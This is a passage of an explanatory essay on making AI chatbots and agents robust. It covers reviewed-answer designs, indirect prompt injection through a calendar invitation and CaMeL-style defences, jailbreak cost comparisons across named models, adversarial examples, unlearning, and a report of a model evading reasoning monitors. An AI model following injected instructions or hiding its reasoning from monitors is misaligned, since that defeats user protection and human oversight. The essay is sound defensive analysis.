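A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and the chatbot acts only if the score is high enough. Someone who fools the comparison should get little out of it, since everything on the list is safe to carry out. However, a customer with a problem the list doesn't cover, such as a sofa that arrived with a stranger's belongings inside, will probably get no help. A classifier that only checks whether a message is about furniture is more flexible, but it offers less protection because the model still writes the answer.

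One chatbot for medicine leaflets has the model find the relevant passages, and the software then displays their approved text word for word. The model can still choose badly and leave out a warning. The chatbot also can't properly answer someone who takes sertraline, an antidepressant, and asks whether paracetamol is safe for a headache, if the leaflet doesn't cover the combination. Under some countries' rules, even telling that person to ask a doctor might count as medical advice.

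A small model trained on curated text is probably the weakest design in the table, although it seems a natural choice for children. Data filtering removes facts better than it removes bad behaviour, users can supply the missing facts, and small models make more mistakes. A company would usually do better to have a capable model choose among approved texts.

Human review works best when there are few decisions and each one matters. Reviewers who have to approve too many things get tired and start approving them unread. In a medical example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the chatbot sends a question to a doctor if its database has no answer, then rewrites the doctor's reply in plain language. In the strictest version, the model doesn't see the patient's words while rewriting, so nothing the patient wrote can distort how it presents the diagnosis, but it also can't tailor the reply to the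 patient's particular worry.

An age check only determines which rules the product applies, so it stops nothing by itself. When researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds, there was no age verification or confirmation of parental consent, according to a summary by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme.

How well per-account limits work depends on how hard it is to get another account. Security Management reports that after OpenAI banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, she opened a second account and carried on. A school-provided app has an advantage because the school can issue one account per pupil and already knows everyone's age.

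The company also decides what its product remembers. Steel and colleagues point out that an API normally treats each request separately unless the app's developer adds memory. They warn that a chatbot that remembers a vulnerable teenager for weeks can deepen the teenager's dependence on it. A homework app could start afresh every day, but it would then forget that a child finds decimals hard.

### Two homework helpers

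Suppose a company wants to use a rented model to help ten-year-olds with their homework. It could build an open chat behind a filter, or it could have teachers write and check 5,000 short explanations for the model to choose from. In the second design, the model reads the child's question and returns the number of one explanation, and ordinary software checks that the number is on the list and displays that explanation. The child never reads anything the model wrote, so a jailbreak can at most bring up the wrong explanation.

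All of the following numbers are invented except the filter's error rates, which are similar to those of good current filters:

- In the open chat, the model would give an answer unfit for a ten-year-old in one exchange in 1,000. The filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones.
- One draft explanation in 10,000 contains something harmful. Two reviewers check each draft, and each independently misses 10% of the problems.
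- The explanations cover 70% of the children's questions, and children see each page equally often.

For the open chat, the expected number of harmful answers per million exchanges is

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50.

For the reviewed pages, it is

700,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.7.

The average of 0.7 combines a large chance of no harm with a small chance of repeated harm. The expected number of bad pages in the whole collection is 5,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.005, so there is about a 99.5% chance that it contains none. If one does slip through, children will see it about 140 times in every million exchanges until somebody removes it. After that it cannot appear again, whereas the open chat can produce a new bad answer in any exchange.

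The open chat's result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Unsuitable answers before filtering | Harmful answers per million if the filter catches 95% | If it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 exchanges | 5 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 3,000 |

The 95% figure comes from tests on plainly harmful requests. A ten-year-old's questions about dieting or a massacre in a history book are harder to judge, so the right-hand column may be more realistic. The reviewed pages do better in every row. Even if the teachers' drafts were about ten times worse than assumed, the reviewed pages would do worse than only the best case in the table.

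The reviewed version is also easier to check. Two people who each spend five minutes on every page can read the whole collection in about 830 working hours combined. The open chat has to be tested by sampling. If a tester finds no failures in *n* exchanges, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that the chat gives fewer than 50 harmful answers per million, the company would therefore need about 60,000 exchanges with no harmful answers, and it would have to start again whenever its supplier changed the model. These exchanges should be ordinary homework questions, since few ten-year-olds try to jailbreak their maths tutor. Burt and colleagues argue that testing with attacks misses most of the risks in typical use.

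What the company loses is usefulness. The reviewed version leaves 300,000 questions per million without a good answer, while the filter wrongly blocks only about 500. That is roughly 6,000 unanswered questions for each harmful answer avoided. They would include:

- "I added 1/3 and 1/4 and got 2/7. What did I do wrong?"
- "Is the ending of my story any good?"
- "Can you explain decimals using football?"
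- "My teacher does long division differently. Which way is right?"
- "Why was there a volcano on the news this morning?"

The company could restore some of these. Adding the tops and bottoms of fractions is a common mistake, so a teacher could write a page about it, and a simple program can check sums. But the company can't prepare comments in advance on a story a child has just written. The app also needs a carefully worded page for a child who types that somebody is hurting her. Answering that message with a lesson on fractions would be a serious failure, even though every word of the lesson is harmless.

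The reviewed version seems better for ten-year-olds, who can take most of the unanswered questions to a teacher or parent. A 16-year-old who wants comments on an essay would get almost nothing from it, so an open chat with a good filter may be worth the extra risk for her.

### When the harm is an action

A bad explanation does harm when somebody reads it. An assistant that can send emails or move money can also do harm by acting, and design helps much more in preventing that second kind of harm.

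Suppose a woman asks her assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. To do this, the assistant has to read her calendar, and a stranger may have sent her an invitation that contains instructions for the assistant. This is an indirect prompt injection. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed a design called CaMeL that limits what such instructions can do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

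1. A planning model reads the woman's request but not her calendar. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the schedule and emails it to her boss.
2. A second model, which has no access to email or any other tool, formats the calendar text.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks the company's rules before every action.

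The stranger's instructions reach only the second model, so they can't add a step to the program. They could still change the wording of the email.

The rules work by labelling data. Anything the software derives from untrusted text is labelled untrusted too. Labels can also record who may read something. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both.

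This protection makes assistants less capable. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, report that designs of this kind reduced the share of completed tasks by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. But they argue that this comparison is unfair because the protected assistant has to finish alone and the unprotected one may take any action, whereas real products usually ask the user before sending or deleting something. So they counted the tasks that an assistant finished without asking anyone. The table gives the results with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model.

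| Design | Tasks completed without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Asks before every action that matters | 24.3% |
| Labels data and asks only if an action would break a rule | 35.5% |
| Also hides untrusted text from the planning model (FIDES) | 50.1% |
| Also tells the planning model the rules (Prudentia) | 59.1% |

By this measure the protected assistants are more useful, because the software can identify which actions don't need approval. With another small model, Prudentia finished 73.2% of tasks and FIDES finished 75.7% when both could request help, but Prudentia needed about half as many approvals.

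In a separate test with simulated websites, injected instructions diverted an ordinary assistant in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None succeeded against Prudentia, which also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary assistant. Those tasks were easy to protect because the assistant only had to post a comment or vote for a post, and could ignore what strangers had written. On AgentDojo, where some tasks require reading such text, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would refuse every harmful request for approval. Real people click "yes" out of habit, which gives a further advantage to a design that needs fewer approvals.

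The protection can also fail when several assistants work together, because one assistant may pass on untrusted data that the next accepts as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version of CaMeL that keeps data and instructions separate across the whole group. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each assistant used it separately and 0.0% with the new version. The new version also reduced the number of completed tasks, but by less with more capable models and only modestly with the strongest. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), other researchers are looking for ways to finish a task by another route when a rule blocks the first one.

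None of this helps when the text itself is harmful. CaMeL and Prudentia both assume that the user is trustworthy and protect the user from other people's text, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks. If a user asks for a plan to attack a substation, there may be no untrusted data to isolate and no action to check, because the assistant only has to write a reply. Allan Brooks's month with ChatGPT involved no forbidden action either. The reviewed homework pages avoid this problem by turning an answer into a choice that software can check, such as "show page 412", but that is possible only if somebody can write the useful answers in advance.

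### My AI and Perplexity

Evidence from finished products is harder to interpret. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test with CNN, Snapchat's My AI refused in 54% of its responses, while ChatGPT and Gemini each helped more than half the time. Perplexity, a search product that also relies partly on other companies' models, helped every time. Whether this means Snap took more care than its suppliers and Perplexity took less depends on which models the two products were running.

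Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* called My AI "just a ChatGPT wrapper". Common Sense Media's *My AI* says it runs on OpenAI's GPT technology, with extra safeguards from Snap. But MediaPost's *Snapchat Brings Google Gemini To 'My AI'* reported that Snap was adding Google's model alongside OpenAI's. Promotional text in App Developer Magazine's *Gemini in Snapchat My AI chatbot* links Gemini mainly to the pictures users send, so an OpenAI model may still have answered the researchers' written questions.

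Whichever company supplied its model, My AI refused more often than that company's own chatbot. Snap's instructions and safeguards are a likely reason, though My AI may also have used a different version of the model. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since each chatbot gave so few responses.

Snap's safeguards are weaker on other subjects. Common Sense Media's reviewers, using teen accounts, easily got My AI to give advice like the tips on sexual intimacy and hiding alcohol that had embarrassed Snap before. My AI gives users a "time-out" if it detects abuse, and parents can restrict access to it, but neither feature prevented those answers.

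Perplexity's case is less clear because the test accounts could have been using any of several models. Its own search model, Sonar, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that the company trained further to make its answers more accurate and readable, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches new ultra-fast AI search model Sonar*. At first only paying customers could use it. An apparently unofficial copy of Perplexity's help page, *What advanced AI models are included in my subscription?*, lists models from several companies and a mode that picks one automatically.

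If the model was Sonar, Perplexity's 100% is hardly different from the 97% for Meta's own chatbot, and Perplexity had added no effective protection to a weakly protected model. The extra training may even have weakened the model's refusals, as training on school mathematics did in Maini and colleagues' experiment. If the model came from a more careful developer, Perplexity's product made it less safe. In either case, no filter stopped a plain request for help with an attack, though a company of Perplexity's size could easily have run such a filter.

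Meta's later results suggest how much such a filter can do. Engadget reported that Meta had told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem. In the audit that Steel and colleagues published the following June, attacks succeeded against Meta AI in only 5% of runs, because a classifier blocked attacks before the model could answer. The audit covered different harms and used different prompts, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much Meta AI improved. Steel and colleagues also describe the blocking as blunt and don't report how many harmless questions Meta AI refused.

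The same audit found no such benefit at Google. Attacks succeeded in 67% of runs against the Gemini app and 62% through the API, a difference that could be due to chance. Attacks succeeded less often against ChatGPT's app (38%) than through OpenAI's API (62%), but the two used different models, so OpenAI's extra safeguards may not be the reason. Snap, Perplexity or a much smaller company could still put a classifier like Meta's in front of a rented model.

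## Does robustness need a scientific breakthrough?

A filter that nobody can beat would need a breakthrough, and the impossibility theorems suggest that for some kinds of harm even a breakthrough wouldn't be enough. Making attacks slow and expensive doesn't seem to need one, since some developers have already done it for a few topics by adding layers and testing them harder, while competitors left known weaknesses open. The case for pessimism comes mostly from image recognition, where researchers have worked on a much simpler problem since 2013 and still haven't solved it.

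### Fooling image classifiers

In 2013 researchers found that a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture. In the best-known example, from 2014, researchers added faint noise to a picture of a panda, and a network that had labelled it correctly then labelled it a gibbon. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

Anyone with a copy of the network can create this noise by calculating how the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then shifting every pixel in the direction that increases the error. Each shift is tiny, but the effects add up over thousands of pixels.

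The most successful general defence is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues set out in 2017. The network learns from the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make:

min_θ E [ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, θ stands for the network's parameters and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The inner part searches for the change δ that increases L the most without moving any pixel by more than ε. The outer part adjusts the parameters to make the resulting L as small as possible, on average (E) over the training pictures. If the inner search takes seven steps per picture, training takes about eight times as much computation.

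Most other defences failed soon after publication. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted, and got past six completely and one partly. Two years later Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 they studied. Many of the broken defences had made the damaging pixel shifts harder to calculate but had not eliminated them. Their inventors had tried the standard attacks, seen them fail, and wrongly concluded that the defences were robust.

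RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, is meant to prevent this by running the same set of strong attacks on every entry. Its standard test uses thumbnail pictures in ten categories, such as cats and lorries, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party tracker, still listed 71.1% as the top score in May 2026, for a model from 2023, compared with 66.1% for the best model from 2021. The tracker seems to be missing some entries, since Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% in 2024. They also estimated that people would get only about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because some attacks make a picture ambiguous, so 100% isn't a sensible target.

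The 2023 model gets 93.27% of the pictures right when nobody attacks it, according to a copy of the ranking in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website. An attacker can therefore flip nearly a quarter of its correct answers. Better performance on ordinary pictures hasn't solved this either. Carlini and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that even where a network outperforms people, an attacker can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing.

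### Why text is harder

Adversarial training needs a limit ε on the attacker and a measure L of error. Language models have no good equivalent of either, as *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains. A jailbreak can be any text, so there is no small region to search for the worst case. Nobody has a formula for "harmful", and people who aren't experts struggle to judge whether bomb-making instructions would work.

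Words also can't be changed by 3% the way a pixel can. Automatic searches for jailbreaks therefore had little to guide them, and Rando and colleagues describe some as close to random. The best attacks they knew of came from people. This makes a defence hard to evaluate, because the failure of an automatic attack is weak evidence that a clever person would fail too.

Scoring the results is also unreliable. Researchers usually ask another language model to decide whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count anything except a refusal as a successful attack. If the defence includes an output filter that resembles the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers, and the defence can get a nearly perfect score. Companies also change their hosted models without announcing it, so an outsider who repeats a test may be testing a different model.

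Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they think the worst case has barely improved. That is a strong argument against expecting the highest grade of robustness soon, but it applies less to the middle grade, which only requires that an attack not be worth carrying out.

The comparison with images is also too harsh in some ways. An image classifier has to give the right answer for every picture, whereas a filter can block anything doubtful. The attackers in RobustBench have a copy of the network and can make unlimited attempts without penalty, while someone attacking ChatGPT has neither advantage and may lose their account. Rando and colleagues worry that relying on such obstacles keeps honest researchers from finding vulnerabilities. That is a fair objection to secrecy, but companies can ban attackers without it.

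### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares how long the institute's own experts took to find a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart. For the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes and used a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new method.

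Both tests covered requests for help with biological misuse, which companies guard more heavily than almost anything else. They measured whether a jailbreak reliably got answers, but not whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. The institute doesn't name the two systems or say that the same company made both. The roughly 40-fold difference is therefore a comparison between two products, not a rate of progress for the whole industry.

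In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. Protection also varies widely between developers. The institute found that some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. It attributes most of this difference to how much effort each company put into its defences and which of its models got the strongest ones.

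By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and it later made partial progress towards one for Fable 5. Seven hours is also only one working day for an expert. That would deter most people who are just curious or angry, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer, but it wouldn't stop an organisation that can hire an expert.

### The same attacks at very different prices

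In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, ran the same attacks on four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes a toolkit that automatically combines parts of known jailbreaks. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and computer attacks.

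| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 guided by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), points out that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist, and concludes that "none of this requires a scientific breakthrough." This is convincing for Grok and Gemini, because two competitors had already stopped the same attacks with publicly described methods.

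The result is less reassuring about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with no successes in 1,000 random attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so if the 1,000 were a fair sample, as many as 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, which are often stronger. The $14,000 is a lower bound that depends on the size of the test. The true cost could be much higher, but a government could easily afford $14,000.

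There is good evidence that most developers could catch up with the leaders through engineering. Whether the leaders can get much further the same way depends on what else they could add.

### Proofs that cover small changes

A certified defence is mathematically guaranteed to withstand every attack of a specified kind, including ones nobody has thought of. For images, the main method is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. A small change to the original picture barely alters the collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

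If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share *p* of the copies get the winning label, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. (Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares.) With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. But the standard RobustBench attack can change all 3,072 colour values in a thumbnail by 8/255, which adds up to 1.74. Even a 99% majority wouldn't guarantee the answer.

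The best results are for smaller changes. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, researchers could guarantee the right answer against changes of size up to 0.5 for 49% of test pictures in 2019 and 71% by 2022. A change of that size, spread evenly over a typical photograph, moves each colour value by about a third of a step on a 255-step scale.

Something similar is possible for text. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, in which a filter checks a prompt, then checks it again with the last word removed, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. If an attacker adds up to 20 words to the end of a harmful request, one of the 21 versions is the original request. The filter therefore catches at least as many padded requests as unpadded ones, whatever the added words are.

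This defence produces more false positives because it has 21 chances to flag a harmless prompt. A false-positive rate of 0.05% could rise to about 1%. The guarantee also disappears if the attacker rewords the request. Even covering 20 words inserted anywhere in a 100-word prompt would mean checking more than 10²⁰ versions. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences for language models while neither harm nor the attacker has a formal definition. This example fits their view, because the proof works only by defining the attacker very narrowly.

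### Making a model forget

Data filtering keeps a model from learning dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge after training, so that the developer doesn't have to retrain the model from scratch.

A developer can completely remove the influence of a single item of training data. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one photograph, it retrains only the model whose part included it. This doesn't work for a subject like biological weapons, where the relevant facts are scattered over many documents and overlap with ordinary virology.

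Developers of language models therefore continue training with two opposing aims, to get worse at text about the dangerous subject and stay equally good at everything else. In simplified form, they minimise

L_keep − λ × L_forget

where each L is the model's prediction error on one kind of text and λ sets how hard to push. A 2024 study that introduced WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, used a more elaborate version that scrambles the model's activations on dangerous topics. One model's biology score fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, while its score for general knowledge fell by only one point. About five-sixths of its advantage over guessing had gone.

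But other researchers later used a small amount of further training to recover most of the knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove. Rando and colleagues also cite several studies in which a model that could no longer state a fact still had it stored in its parameters. At present, unlearning looks more like an unusually thorough form of refusal training than like forgetting. Data filtering held up far longer in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

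Removal that retraining can undo may still be useful for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, since most users can't retrain it. Making the removal permanent in an open-weight model would take a real advance.

### Models that reason about their rules

Ordinary refusal training shows a model examples of requests to decline, from which it must infer the pattern. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches the rules themselves. The model first learns from examples in which it discusses the relevant rules before answering, and OpenAI then rewards answers that follow them. When the model gets an unusual request, it can use the rule's purpose to decide how to respond, instead of relying on the request's similarity to its training examples.

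The UK AI Security Institute lists deliberative alignment and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers among the layers behind the improvement in biology. It doesn't separate their effects, so it is unclear how much reasoning contributed. Cisco's test of Grok 4.1 Fast best isolates the effect of reasoning. Switching on the reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 45 percentage points. However, that shows the value of reasoning in general, and xAI may not have taught Grok its rules by OpenAI's method.

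The weakness is that the model still makes the judgment, and the user's text can influence the model. A longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to notice a trick, but also to justify making an exception. Developers can have a separate monitor read the reasoning, as FAR.AI recommends, but the monitor can't catch anything the written reasoning leaves out. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests.

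### Automated testing and repair

Developers could also use AI systems to search continuously for jailbreaks, and retrain the filter whenever they find one. The system generates attacks, runs them, has a judge pick out the harmful answers, adds those to the filter's training data and checks that the new filter doesn't block too many harmless requests. This is the same min-max formula, but a search program replaces the inner calculation.

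Timm and colleagues give some reason to think this would work. Experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search did, but both methods tended to succeed on the same combinations of model and topic. Across ten combinations, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer can use an automatic search, which takes little effort, to find where experts will succeed, then use the results as training data for the repair.

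How quickly the developer fixes each jailbreak matters a great deal. The table shows the share of the time that an attacker has a working jailbreak. It assumes that the attacker starts looking for a new one as soon as the old one stops working, that each search takes the same number of hours, and that the developer learns of each jailbreak immediately.

| Hours to find a jailbreak | Repair takes 14 days | Repair takes 1 day | Repair takes 1 hour |
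|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 98% | 77% | 13% |
| 100 | 77% | 19% | 1% |

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June took about two weeks. At that speed, even a filter that takes 100 hours to beat would be open most of the time to someone this persistent. Cutting the repair time to a day would help as much as making the search for a jailbreak 14 times as long. The table understates how long filters stay open, because developers don't learn of every jailbreak immediately. The average also doesn't matter to someone who needs a working jailbreak for only one evening.

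The search also finds only the kinds of attack it can generate, and the repairs may not protect against attacks on other topics. FAR.AI found 10 expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas the newer model did about as badly or worse. Each repair can also add false positives, as Anthropic's did for programmers. A developer that ran this loop without a firm limit on wrongful blocking would end up with a filter like the one that refused 44% of traffic.

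### Does more capable AI help attackers or defenders?

So far, capability by itself hasn't made models much more robust. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on hard science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

The evidence from 2026 is similarly mixed. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the most capable public models in July and resisted every attack in FAR.AI's test, but so did their less capable predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3. OpenAI observed that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart, Sol, resisted jailbreaks less well in some respects, so it had to adjust what the models refuse. Mowshowitz says the changes only partly fixed the problem.

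A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the filter doesn't improve with it. The institute gives the example of a user and a model conversing in a language or code that a weaker monitor can't follow. This is a practical example of the gap in capability that Ball and colleagues used in their proofs.

As AI improves, automation will probably favour the defender of a single well-run service. The developer can test its filter with an unreleased model, make millions of attempts without getting banned, and see exactly which layer failed. Attackers will have strong models too, but they can only test the filter through the public service.

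Protecting the public as a whole may not require a scientific breakthrough. An attacker who can't break Fable 5 for $14,000 can try Grok for $58, so a better filter on Fable 5 protects people only from what Grok can't do. The cost of building a model with a given ability also falls quickly, so eventually someone will offer the same ability with weak safeguards or none. The institute argues that strong defences on the leading models give people time to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software before attackers can find the flaws cheaply. That time is valuable, but a filter doesn't have to work forever to provide it.

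### What each advance could achieve

The lowest grade of robustness blocks plain requests for harmful content, the middle grade makes an attack not worth carrying out, and the highest would stop every attacker. None of the four advances looks likely to reach the highest grade for harmful content in general.

| Advance | Grade it could plausibly reach | Can an application-layer company use it without the model's weights? |
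|---|---|---|
| Certified guarantees | Highest, but only against a narrow kind of attack such as added words | Yes, around its own filter |
| Unlearning | Middle, for factual knowledge in a hosted model | No, only the supplier can |
| Reasoning about rules | Lowest alone, middle with other layers | Yes, by renting a reasoning model or using one as a filter |
| Automated testing and repair | Middle, while the repairs keep coming | Partly: it can test the whole product but repair only its own layers |

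Of these, automated testing is probably the best investment for a small company. A toymaker can have one rented model play a curious six-year-old in thousands of conversations and another read the transcripts, then fix what it can by changing its own filter and instructions. The toymaker needs its supplier's permission to run these tests, because many alarming requests from one account look like an attack. If the tests reveal a weakness in the model itself, the toymaker can report it, block the topic entirely or switch to another supplier. FAR.AI's prices suggest that the choice of supplier can make more than a hundredfold difference.
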